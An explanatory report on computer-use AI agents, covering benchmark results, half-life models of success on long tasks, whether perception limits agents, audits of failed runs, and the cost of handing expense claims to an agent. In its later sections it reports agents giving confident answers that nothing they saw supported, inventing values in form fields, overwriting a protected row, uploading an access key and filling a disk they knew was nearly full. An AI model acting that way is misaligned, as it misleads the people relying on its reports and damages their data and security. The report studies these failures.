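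With this critic, Gemini 3 Flash's average success on web, phone and desktop tasks rose from 41.4% to 50.4%. An earlier critic, GUI-Critic-R1, lowered it to 36.1%. Lee and colleagues argue that earlier critics relied too much on the agent's description of what it meant to do. A description such as "Click Submit" sounds right even when the coordinates belong to the button next to it. Checking clicks and keeping a record of progress both contributed to the gain.

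### Completion and repair in OSWorld 2.0

The results by task length in *OSWORLD 2.0* roughly match what the formula predicts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a skilled person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the plotted models completed any of the longer ones. Partial scores stayed high, so the agents were still getting many parts of the tasks right. With only 108 tasks spread over several length groups, the zero completion rate is less certain than the downward trend.

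XLANG Lab and its collaborators also classified what the agents were doing throughout their runs. Recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of every model's effort. For Claude Opus 4.7, recovery was under 2% and repair about 3%. The agents failed at least four tasks in five, so they did little recovery and repair even though there was plenty left to fix.

Agents sometimes noticed a problem and carried on, and sometimes never checked for one. In the benchmark's long expense claim, the agent read the rules for account codes, compared the receipts with the bank charges and submitted the report, but submitting it didn't establish that the fields were right. Claude Opus 4.7 kept much of the evidence throughout, but details of the daily allowance and the attachments had changed by the time it submitted. It had kept those details only in its running notes, which became less exact as the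 task went on, so no single click explains the failure.

### The half-life model

Much of the discussion of long tasks uses a continuous version of the simple formula. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. This chance is the hazard rate. If it is constant, success halves over a fixed length of task h, as a radioactive substance does over its half-life:

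success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, not the time the agent takes. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

Ord based the model on about 170 software, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks from the research organisation METR. The model fitted the data roughly as well as METR's curve, which has an extra parameter. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

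The inference about recovery is weak, because the formula with a recovery rate is also a constant raised to the power n and so also produces a half-life. An agent that errs on 0.2% of steps and never recovers has the same curve as one that errs on 2% and repairs nine errors out of ten. The curve shows how often unrepaired errors occur, but not how many errors the agent repaired.

The simple form of the model has also run into trouble with the data. It predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts the 80% length at a quarter to a sixth. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that the hazard rate probably isn't constant. The revised model adds a parameter k:

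success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The value of s sets the time scale. If k is 1, this is the half-life model again, and if k is below 1, success falls more slowly on long tasks and faster on short ones. The estimates cluster around 0.6 for AI agents and are about 0.37 for people. For an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks, the two versions differ considerably:

| Length of task for a person | Constant hazard | k = 0.6 |
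|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |

The two models differ most when the required reliability is high. Under a constant hazard, this agent would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 52 seconds, but with k at 0.6 that limit falls to about three seconds. Ord considers such estimates very uncertain, because another curve that fits the data equally well gives a task length 20 times as long as the revised model does.

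Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curve can't show that agents become less error-prone as they get further into a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half four hours. An agent would complete 45% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard that gave 45% at one hour would give only 4% at four. The slow decline comes entirely from the mixture, since nearly all the successes at four hours are on the easier kind of task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao also shows that k can be below 1 even when the hazard rises during every task.

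OSWorld tasks differ in difficulty. RoTS-32B succeeded in 47.4% of its runs and completed 33.8% of the tasks in all four attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only about 5% of them in all four.

Zhao also tested whether the same early steps are equally hard in short and long tasks, as both of Ord's versions require. The tasks were chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next, so a computer could check every step. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, attempted 100 chains eight times each at 24 steps and eight times each at 48, with the same first 24 steps at both lengths. It got all of those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short chains and 573 of 800 runs of the long ones. A model from another family, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when the length rose from 48 to 96 steps.

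Errors also became more frequent later in the runs. About 72% of the 48-step runs were still correct after 24 steps, but no more than about 22% were correct at the end. With a constant chance of error at each step, at least half would have been correct at the end.

These were small models doing arithmetic without a screen, and the longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to cause much of the effect. A computer-use agent's record also grows as it works, so something similar could happen in a long workflow, though Zhao's experiments don't test that. An agent that fills in the date and account code correctly in nearly every short expense claim may get the same two fields right less often during a two-hour job.

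## Does perception limit what these agents can do?

Researchers often describe perception as the main obstacle for computer-use agents. Xie and colleagues called grounding "a critical bottleneck" in 2025. *CUA-Suite* (2026), which presents a large set of recorded demonstrations for training agents, still cites an earlier finding that grounding was the main limit on one desktop benchmark. The reasoning behind this view runs roughly as follows:

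1. An agent that acts on a screen has to ground its actions.
2. Grounding fails often enough to matter.
3. When grounding improves and nothing else changes, agents complete more tasks.
4. So perception is the main limit on what agents can do.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if the other three statements are true, because better grounding might add five points to an agent's success rate while better planning would add thirty. The conclusion also covers all perception, including noticing a faint tick in a box, whereas the other statements concern only grounding.

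### Doing the work without the screen

The argument doesn't apply to an agent that can do the job with code or commands. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared screen agents with command agents on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. Both kinds of agent had the same starting state, goal and automatic final checks. Screen agents could use only screenshots, the mouse and the keyboard. Command agents had to use "skills", ready-made commands for a particular program, such as one that adds a labelled shape to a diagram, and couldn't edit files directly.

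The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%. The gap was much wider when both agents ran on the same model. GPT-5.4 completed only 24.3% with commands, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 55.9% on the screen and 24.3% with commands.

Missing commands explain much of this. The original skills could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions in the final checks. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 fill the gaps, and its score rose to 69.3%. They treat this as an upper bound because the repairs relied on the checks to identify what was missing.

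| Type of work | Screen (GPT-5.4) | Original commands (GPT-5.5) | Repaired commands (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Audio | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| 3D design | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| All 12 types | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

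The screen agent still performed better in the browser and in spreadsheets after the repairs. The repaired commands covered every condition in the checks, so the remaining failures probably came from how the command-using agent chose and combined them.

The better approach seems to depend on how a program presents the task. When asked to draw a four-page diagram of a software system, every command agent succeeded by creating the pages, shapes and connecting lines directly. Every screen agent failed, typically because it ran out of steps partway through the drawing. When asked to add four chapter labels to an audio recording, every screen agent succeeded by using the program's menus, but every command agent failed because the available commands didn't reliably create labels.

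Outside such an experiment, an agent can mix the two. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.8 that works mainly in code and calls a screen-using helper only when it finds no other way. It fully completed 26.9% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, compared with 20.6% for the same model in the benchmark's own setup, and the cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80. The lead is only about seven tasks out of 108, so part of it may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the ninefold drop in cost.

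The helper worked on only 28 of the 108 tasks, yet restricting the system to the command line lowered its partial score from 61.6% to 45.9%, below the ordinary screenshot agent's 54.8%. The restricted version may also have lacked StateAct's separate browser helper, which reads page code, so losing the screen may not explain the whole drop.

Yang and colleagues say that an agent needs the screen when the result is visual, as in photo editing or page layout. It also needs the screen to drag something across a canvas, close a dialog that no script can reach, or read a value that appears only there. In practice, agents also need the screen for programs that lack good commands, such as the old expense portal. Grounding is therefore no longer necessary for much office work, but about a quarter of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks still involved the screen even for an agent designed to avoid it.

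Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues instead that agents turn to code because they are bad at using the interface, which would mean that code hides the bottleneck without removing it. In one example, a task to buy a train ticket, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus both skipped the website and sent the order straight to the server. Steelman Labs has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it is developing a rival design, with a separate fast model to control the mouse.

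The company has a point, since a benchmark that gives full marks for bypassing a page can't show whether the agent could have used it. But the company also says that agents bypassed most tasks, whereas *OSWORLD 2.0* puts the figure at about a third for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents also have some success when they have to use the screen, as GPT-5.4's 59.1% shows. The complaint is more convincing for fast-moving screens. According to Steelman Labs, people complete over 95% of the simple browser challenges in a benchmark called WebGames, and models do far worse.

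### What a better grounder added in 2025

The best evidence that grounding affects task success comes from experiments that replaced only the grounder. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MMBench-GUI*, tested agents on 719 tasks in single applications and 248 that involved several. They also measured how well each model could point at a described target. With a limit of 50 steps, the results were:

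| Agent | Pointing accuracy | Single-application tasks | Multi-application tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 2.9% | 9.35% | 3.68% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | 64.3% | 23.02% | 6.00% |
| GPT-4o as planner, UI-TARS-1.5-7B as grounder | 64.3% | 26.60% | 8.78% |

GPT-4o understood screens moderately well, scoring between 53% and 60% on multiple-choice questions about their content, after an adjustment for the number of options. But it was very poor at locating elements on the screen, and adding a separate grounder multiplied its success on single-application tasks by 2.8. A better planner with a similar grounder multiplied success by only 1.15. Wang and colleagues conclude that visual grounding is the primary bottleneck.

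However, replacing the grounder was a bigger change than replacing the planner. The new grounder hit almost two targets in three, while GPT-4o had hit about one in 35. Judging by the numbers, the planner comparison was between UI-TARS-1.5-7B planning for itself and GPT-4o planning for it. UI-TARS was trained specifically to operate interfaces, so it may have planned these tasks nearly as well as GPT-4o. If the experiment had started with a planner as weak at planning as GPT-4o was at pointing, planning could easily have looked like the bottleneck.

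The results on multi-application tasks are a further reason for doubt. In one task, the agent has to look up a conference date online and enter it in a calendar under the year 2090. The grounder more than doubled GPT-4o's success on such tasks, but together they still failed over 90% of them. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to poor memory across applications and to missing actions, such as a command for switching browser tabs, which several agents lacked.

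Xie and colleagues found a similar effect on OSWorld with their own grounder, Jedi. GPT-4o alone completed 5.0% of the tasks. With Jedi-7B as grounder, it completed 22.7% within 15 steps and 27.0% within 100. With the smaller Jedi-3B, it completed 22.4% within 15 steps, although Jedi-3B scored about three points lower than Jedi-7B on OSWorld-G. Adding either grounder evidently made far more difference to GPT-4o's results than the choice between them.

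A third experiment gave the model a hint about where to act. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,209 still screenshots on which an agent must set a control to an exact state, such as a slider to a certain value or a calendar to a certain date. The agent answers with the point where it would click or release the mouse. The best of eight models had an average success rate of 22.8% across computers, websites and phones. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 14.9 points when a visual aid based on GPT-4o described the target and drew a box around the place to act.

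Better localisation would clearly help with controls like these, but the aid supplies some of the reasoning as well as a location. To place the box for "set the volume to 75%", GPT-4o has to work out how far along the slider 75% is, so the other model doesn't have to. On the other hand, GPT-4o is poor at pointing, and a more accurate box might have added more than 14.9 points. Each item is a single action on a still image, so the experiment also doesn't show how many more tasks an agent would finish.

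All three experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, most of which were bad at pointing to targets on the screen. The best models now hit over 90% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, so a separate grounder can help them far less. In OSWorld-Pro, the strongest models rarely missed their targets when clicking. In 2025, better grounding was an important way to help agents complete more tasks. It probably still helps small models, and it probably still helps with actions such as dragging, but it is likely to help the best models only slightly with clicks.

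### What the strongest agents get wrong

*OSWORLD 2.0* gives the most detailed account of how frontier agents fail at long tasks. Based on recorded runs, it concludes that agents mostly carry out individual actions well but lose track of the task as a whole. They forget constraints that the user stated, miss information that arrives while they are working, guess when they should ask, and skip checks.

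In one task, the agent has to record approved purchases in a workbook while the rules change in a team chat. One message overrides an earlier rule, and a later one changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook's structure intact but missed a colleague's approval of one purchase. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. More accurate clicking would not have prevented either mistake.

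The researchers also looked at which difficulties actually stopped an agent, because an agent may fail before it reaches the hard part of a task. All three models in this analysis were weak at recovering and keeping track of hidden state, meaning facts the instructions don't supply. In the long expense claim, the agent has to realise that it should look in the earlier report for the employee's details, which it can read easily once the report is open.

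This account describes recurring patterns but doesn't measure how much each contributes. A few cases are hard to classify. In a task with the design program FreeCAD, agents read the dimensions from an engineering drawing and built a bracket that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry. They may have misread the drawing, or read it correctly and then lost track of which dimension belonged to which part.

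Agents' results on short tasks in the same benchmark support the perception argument. Of the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, 44.4% were hard for agents, meaning that agents' average partial score was below 30%, and only 11.1% were easy. If agents failed only because they lose track over long periods, they should have done much better on these tasks. The researchers attribute the difficulty mainly to tasks that require reacting quickly, such as closing a moving pop-up, or checking an edited image or video by eye.

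The 44.4% probably overstates the problem for the best agents. It is based on the average score of five models, some much weaker than others, so a task could count as hard even if the best model did fairly well on it. The percentages also correspond to exact ninths, which suggests that the group of short tasks was small. The two examples involve different skills from ordinary grounding, and the problem with the moving pop-up was delay.

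Yang and colleagues' code-first agent seldom has to look at the screen, so its results give a rough test of how much perception matters on these tasks. The completion rate rose by about six points, and the agent still failed to complete 73% of the tasks. The gain should have been much larger if screen reading were the main limit. Working in code has its own difficulties, which may have cancelled out part of the benefit, but the result still makes it unlikely that perception was the main limit on Claude Opus 4.8's performance.

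The remaining errors were mostly wrong values. Before finishing, StateAct has a separate checker inspect the saved files and data without seeing the agent's account of its work. The checker reliably caught missing or unsaved results, such as a calendar import that had saved only eight of 14 events. But it approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, mostly because it couldn't work out the right values independently. Yang and colleagues attribute most of these to faulty reasoning. However, an agent that rarely uses the screen will make few visual errors, so their finding doesn't carry over to agents that work from screenshots.

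### An audit of 150 failed runs

Measuring how often each kind of error occurs requires classifying failed runs. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for 150 runs from five web and desktop benchmarks in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. Two language models examined every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104, including all those on which the models disagreed.

The audit first checked whether each agent had really failed. In 23 cases (15.3%), the agent had succeeded or the task was broken. One agent correctly listed the five books a question asked for, but the benchmark's automatic check rejected its answer. Another had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. Five more cases were unclear. The true rate of wrong verdicts could plausibly be from 10% to 22%. Because the audit covered only runs marked as failures, it can't show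 how often benchmarks pass incorrect work.

These wrong verdicts matter for the bottleneck argument because any study that doesn't check for them will assign causes to failures that never happened. The problem probably grows as agents improve, because real failures become rarer while the broken tasks remain and make up a larger share of recorded failures.

The researchers then assigned each of the 122 genuine failures to the earliest mistake that made the run unsuccessful:

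| Earliest decisive mistake | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action without noticing that it had no effect | 36 | 29.5% |
| Stopped too early or checked the result badly | 12 | 9.8% |
| Planning, such as ignoring part of the request | 43 | 35.2% |
| Wrong place or wrong control | 9 | 7.4% |
| Other execution errors | 8 | 6.6% |
| Other or unclear | 14 | 11.5% |

Dong and colleagues group the first two rows as verification and feedback, the largest category at 39.3%. Planning comes next, and execution, which includes grounding, accounts for only 13.9%. Grouped this way, the audit is strong evidence against the perception argument.

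The largest group of failures, 36 runs, may also involve perception. In one run, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". It had apparently found the right control but failed to register that the screen hadn't changed. Dong and colleagues call this a feedback failure, but it could equally well be a failure to perceive the state of the screen. If we add these 36 runs to the nine grounding errors, perception accounts for 36.9% of the failures, slightly more than planning.

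So the ranking depends on a choice of category and on judgements that are hard to make consistently. In 92.7% of cases, the two language models agreed on whether an agent had failed, but they agreed only moderately on why, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The web runs came from a collection released in 2025, so many of the agents were probably weaker than current ones.

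### Small models and crowded screens

For small models, the evidence still suggests that perception is the main limit. In *UIAnchor*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the failures of two open models that operate phones, one with four billion parameters and one with seven billion. They attribute 59.3% of the failures to perception (31.5% to errors about elements, 16.7% to clicks and 11.1% to actions) and 27.8% to planning. The rest came from app problems or running out of steps.

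Phones are a demanding test for a small model because many targets are only about five millimetres wide and similar icons sit close together, many without text. Phones also have limited power and memory, so a small model is what one would want to run on them. The researchers warn that larger models may fail in different ways.

The 59.3% may be too high because it includes the category "action", which may cover cases in which the agent saw the screen correctly but chose to type when it should have swiped. Without that category, the share is 48.1%, still well above the share for planning. The study draws on about 3,100 recorded runs, but all the percentages are multiples of 1/54, so the breakdown may rest on as few as 54 failures.

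The type of interface can matter as much as the size of the model. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld and WebForge, a web benchmark. They counted a mistake as a grounding error only if the agent meant to use the right control, chose a suitable action and still missed. The grounding error rate was 27.5% on OSWorld and 70.0% on WebForge, whose pages are densely packed with small targets.

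The pattern reversed for operations that stay hidden until the agent opens a menu or uses a shortcut. Failure to find them affected 67.1% of cases on OSWorld and 8.0% on WebForge, because desktop programs keep many commands in menus while web pages tend to show them. The WebForge sample had only 50 tasks, but these differences are too large to attribute to chance. GPT-5.4-mini's main bottleneck therefore differs between the two benchmarks.

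### Where the studies draw the line

The studies don't measure the same thing when they count errors of perception or grounding:

| Study | Agents | Errors closest to perception | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Various, on web and desktop | Wrong place or wrong control | 7.4% |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini, on desktop | Right control, missed click | 27.5% |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini, on desktop | Misread the state of the screen | 73.1% |
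| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.4, on desktop | Couldn't find or reach the right control | 38.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Small open models, on phones | Wrong element, click or action | 59.3% |

The first row can't be compared directly with the second and third. Dong and colleagues give each run a single cause, the earliest decisive one. Choi and colleagues attach every label they find evidence for, so their four labels add up to 250% on OSWorld. A misclick that the agent soon corrects might get a label in their study, but it would never count as the cause of failure in the audit.

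Studies with different categories can classify the same failure differently. Suppose the agent misses the faint tick in the expense portal's "Paid personally" box, clears the box while believing that it has ticked it, and submits the claim. Choi and colleagues would probably record both a misread screen and a cognitive failure, their term for mistakes about the task or about what an action achieved. The audit has no category for misreading a visible state, so it would probably classify the run under poor verification. *GUI vs. CLI* merged failures to check the result into two broader categories, so it would probably count the run as a workflow problem.

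Part of the difficulty is that the records don't always show what went wrong. *Tactile* (2026) points out that working from screenshots combines three separate decisions: which object the agent means, which physical action to take, and what would confirm that it worked. If a log shows a click at (642, 318) followed by an unchanged screen, any of the three could have been wrong.

Model strength can't explain all the disagreement, because two studies that tested GPT-5.4 emphasise different problems. Zhang and colleagues call grounding a key contributor to the gap between agents and people in complex work such as document editing. They found that even GPT-5.4 made coordinate errors far more often on complex operations than on simple clicks. In *GUI vs. CLI*, 61.3% of 80 sampled GPT-5.4 failures were workflow problems, such as steps in the wrong order or a missing confirmation. The studies used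 different tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement. But *GUI vs. CLI* also has no separate category for clicks that miss their target, so any misclicks must have been counted as navigation or workflow problems.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4 failed because it didn't know the workflow. For 176 tasks, they gave it the steps a person would follow, including which menu to open and when to save. The success rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference of one task. The agent finished about 20% faster, so it seems to have used the instructions. Most of the failures labeled "workflow" must therefore have had some other cause. Difficulty finding controls and difficulty keeping track of the screen's state are both plausible causes, but the experiment doesn't separate them.

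Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini full screenshots from similar past tasks as a kind of memory. The share of failures that involved a misread screen fell from 73.1% to 69.6%, and cognitive failures fell from 82.6% to 75.0%. But grounding errors rose from 27.5% to 36.1%, perhaps because the extra images distracted the model. Task success was 6.8 points higher when the researchers supplied small crops around the relevant controls instead of full screenshots. Improving an agent's understanding of the screen can evidently make its clicking worse, so it is risky to treat perception as one ability with one error rate.

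Perception, in the narrow sense of hitting a visible target, still limits agents when the model is small, the screen is crowded or the action is unusual, such as dragging. It no longer seems to be what stops the best agents in ordinary office software. Perception may matter as much as planning if it also includes noticing whether an action worked, though the best evidence for this comes from agents that are now fairly old. No comparable count of failures exists for the newest models. OpenAI and Anthropic report how often their models hit a target but not how often the models misjudge the result of an action.

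Some facts aren't visible in a screenshot. A spreadsheet cell that shows 1,240 may contain a formula or a number that someone typed, and the two look identical. Yang and colleagues point out that no vision model can recover information that the image doesn't contain. The agent can click the cell and read the formula bar, but it must first infer that the difference might matter.

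## Handing over work to an agent that can misread the screen

For an employee who hands an expense claim to an agent, it matters more how often the claim comes back wrong and how serious the consequences are. The employee has little reason to care whether the mistakes come from perception or planning. Benchmarks are only a partial guide, because they average over many different tasks, while the employee gives the agent much the same task every month.

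### Average success and repeated runs

If an agent gets 90% of expense claims right and its failures are independent, the chance of ten correct claims in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Roughly two in three employees who submit ten claims would have at least one incorrect claim.

The same 90% could also mean that the agent always succeeds for nine employees and always fails for a tenth, whose receipts come in an unusual format. The tenth employee would discover the problem on the first claim, provided that somebody checked it. Independent failures are harder to manage because a run of successes is only weak evidence of reliability. An agent that fails 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting ten claims in a row right.

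Real agents fall between these extremes. For example, RoTS-32B averaged 47.4% on OSWorld, and nearly 14 of those points came from tasks it completed in some attempts but not others.

*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents keep working when the screen changes. The benchmark has 136 simple tasks, such as picking a date or finding an item in a menu, and 90 complex ones, including workflows in imitations of Salesforce, SAP, Workday and Concur, an expense system that does the same job as the portal. The researchers ran every task at three screen resolutions. They work for UiPath, an automation company whose own agent came first.

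| Agent | Simple, 1024×768 | Simple, 1080p | Simple, 4K | Complex, 1080p | Complex, 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UiPath's agent with GPT-5 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 69.1% | 28.4% | 11.9% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 91.2% | 84.6% | 35.3% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 37.5% | 11.9% | 4.5% |

Two of the three agents passed most of the simple tasks on a smaller screen but failed most of them on a 4K screen. These are 2025 models, and newer ones accept larger images, so the drop is probably smaller now. But an employee who tests an agent on a laptop can't assume it will work as well on a large monitor.

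People completed 97.9% of the simple tasks and 61.2% of the complex ones, which the researchers treat as a realistic ceiling for current AI systems. The 61.2% appears to be a plain average of the scores on seven groups of tasks. People scored 100% on one group, which used a project board, and between 50% and 62.5% on the other six. A trained employee would surely do better than these participants, who had never used the programs, had to type some answers in a strict data format, and failed a whole task for one mistake. The agents' scores on complex tasks are also rough, since the percentages fit a total of 67 tasks, not 90.

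Cristescu and colleagues suggest breaking complex work into simple steps that agents can do reliably, but that helps only if something checks the steps. If an agent has a 91.2% chance of completing each simple task and failures are independent, it would complete all ten of a set of ten about 40% of the time. The study doesn't report repeated runs under identical conditions, so we can't tell from it how often an agent that handled the March claim would also handle the same claim in April.

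### When handing over the claim saves time

Suppose the claim takes the employee 20 minutes by hand and checking a finished claim takes 4. An error that nobody notices costs 180 minutes, because the accounts department sends the claim back weeks later and the employee has to work out what happened. If the agent fails on a fraction f of claims, the average cost in minutes is:

without checking = 180 × f

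with a perfect check = 4 + 20 × f

The second line assumes that the employee redoes every failed claim by hand. At a failure rate of 10%, delegating takes an average of 6 minutes with a perfect check and 18 minutes without one, both less than the 20 minutes needed to do the work by hand. At 12%, unchecked delegation takes 21.6 minutes, so the employee would do better to fill in the form. The break-even failure rate for unchecked delegation is 20/180, or about 11%.

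No check is perfect, though. If it catches a share d of the errors, the cost becomes

4 + f × (20 × d + 180 × (1 − d))

| Failure rate | Unchecked | Perfect check | Check that catches half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 min | 4.2 min | 5.0 min |
| 5% | 9.0 min | 5.0 min | 9.0 min |
| 10% | 18.0 min | 6.0 min | 14.0 min |
| 12% | 21.6 min | 6.4 min | 16.0 min |
| 20% | 36.0 min | 8.0 min | 24.0 min |

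A check that catches half the errors saves 4 minutes at a 10% failure rate, saves nothing at 5%, and wastes time at 1%. A check saves time only when the failure rate (f) times the share of errors it catches (d) is above 2.5%. To break even, it has to catch a quarter of the errors at a 10% failure rate and all of them at 2.5%. Checking therefore becomes harder to justify on average as agents improve, even though each missed error still wastes as much time.

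The check catches different errors depending on what the employee compares. If the agent misread €184.50 as €134.50, the employee will find the error only by opening the receipt, and four minutes may not be enough to open every receipt.

The example also slightly favors working by hand, because it assumes that the employee never makes a mistake. If 2% of handmade claims contained an unnoticed error, working by hand would take 23.6 minutes on average, including the time lost to errors, and unchecked delegation would break even at an agent error rate of about 13%. However, the example favors delegation by leaving out the time it takes to instruct the agent. It also treats a certain loss of 18 minutes as equal to a one-in-ten chance of losing three hours, which many people wouldn't.

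### Successful answers without evidence

A check of the finished work can approve an answer that the agent had no grounds for giving. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on live websites. Each of its 220 tasks, 70 in English and 150 in Korean, lists the facts that an agent must see on the site to justify its answer. For instance, if the request is for compact furniture for occasional guests, the agent must see the item's dimensions and evidence that it can serve as a bed and suits a small room. The agent can choose any suitable product and reach it by any route.

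An AI judge then scored each run at three levels. Task success means the final answer appears to meet the request. Evidence success also requires the necessary facts to have appeared in the agent's screenshots. Grounded success also requires the answer's main claims to follow from what the agent saw.

| Agent, English tasks | Task success | Evidence success | Grounded success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1% | 70.0% | 55.7% |
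| Claude | 80.0% | 57.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT | 70.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% |

Claude scores 10 points higher than GPT on task success but almost 16 points lower on grounded success. A company that chose between them by task success, the usual measure, would pick the agent that more often gives unsupported answers.

Gemini's agent appeared to succeed in 183 runs across both languages. In 107, the evidence was there and supported the answer. In 48, the agent saw the required facts but claimed more than they supported, and in 28 it never saw all of the required facts. Three people reviewed 27 runs that the judge had put in this last group, and all three agreed that evidence was missing in 25.

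In one run, the agent had to find out what the health site WebMD says about burnout. It reached a search page with loosely related results such as "Diabetes Burnout", then reported that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, although no such statement had appeared on the screen. In another run, an agent recommended a beginner's course on Coursera without leaving the landing page.

Some of these answers may well be right. The judge decided task success from the request and the answer, so a convincing answer could count as a success even if it was false. The standard for evidence is strict, and Nam and colleagues acknowledge that it may penalise reasonable common sense. But an unsupported answer is a poor basis for repeated work. Suppose the agent doesn't open the company's policy and enters 4100 as the account code for hotels because that is the code it usually sees. Its hotel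 claims will pass until the policy changes, and then they will all be wrong.

Agents don't seem to need much longer runs to check the evidence. On the Korean tasks, Gemini's grounded successes took 15.9 steps on average, and its task successes took 18.9. The grounded successes may have come from easier tasks, so this doesn't prove that checking adds no steps.

### Why the same misclick can be harmless or serious

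The 180 minutes in the delegation example is an average over errors with very different consequences. A click that lands three pixels below a button usually does nothing if the space there is empty. In a calendar, a click that misses the right date selects another valid one. Cristescu and colleagues found calendars particularly troublesome, with agents clicking the right day number in the wrong month. If an agent picks 14 April instead of 14 March, the portal accepts the date without warning.

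A wrong month in the date field is visible to anyone who looks, but other errors are harder to spot. Cristescu and colleagues also saw agents put plausible invented values into fields that should have stayed empty, and make "corrections" to text they were supposed to copy. Someone who has only the finished form can't tell an invented cost centre from a real one.

Software can catch some misreadings. An IBAN, the international format for bank account numbers, contains check digits, so the portal can reject most misread ones, but an amount has no check digits. Such checks matter because early agents often read text off the screen when they could have copied it exactly. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that Operator, an agent from January 2025, almost always retyped values such as access keys and Bitcoin addresses from sight, and that it got characters wrong.

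The same document contains a rare test of everyday mistakes. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. It found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were at least partly irreversible or possibly severe:

- an email to the wrong recipient
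- two cases of removing labels from many emails at once
- a medication reminder with the wrong date
- a food order with the wrong item

OpenAI doesn't say what caused the errors. A click one row too low in a list of contacts, or one cell off in a calendar, would be enough to cause at least two of them. If the eight small errors took up 5 minutes each and the other five 180 minutes each, the five would account for 96% of the time lost. An agent could therefore make half as many mistakes and save its users almost no time, if it eliminated only small ones.

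Whether a change can be reversed also depends on what people can reconstruct later. Putting a label back on an email takes a moment if someone knows the email had it. But an agent that clears a label from 400 emails also destroys the record of which emails had it, which people would need to restore the label.

With only 100 prompts, the true share of serious errors could plausibly have been from 2% to 11%, and Operator is nearly two years old. OpenAI's September 2026 benchmark for safe computer use consists of tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour, so the results are a poor guide to how an agent would handle an ordinary expense claim. GPT-6 Astra's rate of bad outcomes was 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions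 or lose data, but gives no figures. The improvement is probably real, but the employee would learn more from a repeat of the 100 everyday prompts.

### Damage outside the task

Some of the most serious errors don't appear in the finished work. For part of its benchmark, *OSWORLD 2.0* adds checks for side effects such as damaged documents, leaked passwords and changed security settings, but the checks don't affect the task score.

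In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and upload it to GitLab, a site for sharing code. It displayed a file of passwords and keys and dismissed them as irrelevant. It later read a program that contained an access key and uploaded it anyway. The run got full marks, but a hidden check found the key in the uploaded files. In another run, an agent noticed that about 398 MB of disk space was free, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk.

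Neither agent misread the screen. Both had the relevant fact in view and did nothing with it, so sharper vision wouldn't have helped.

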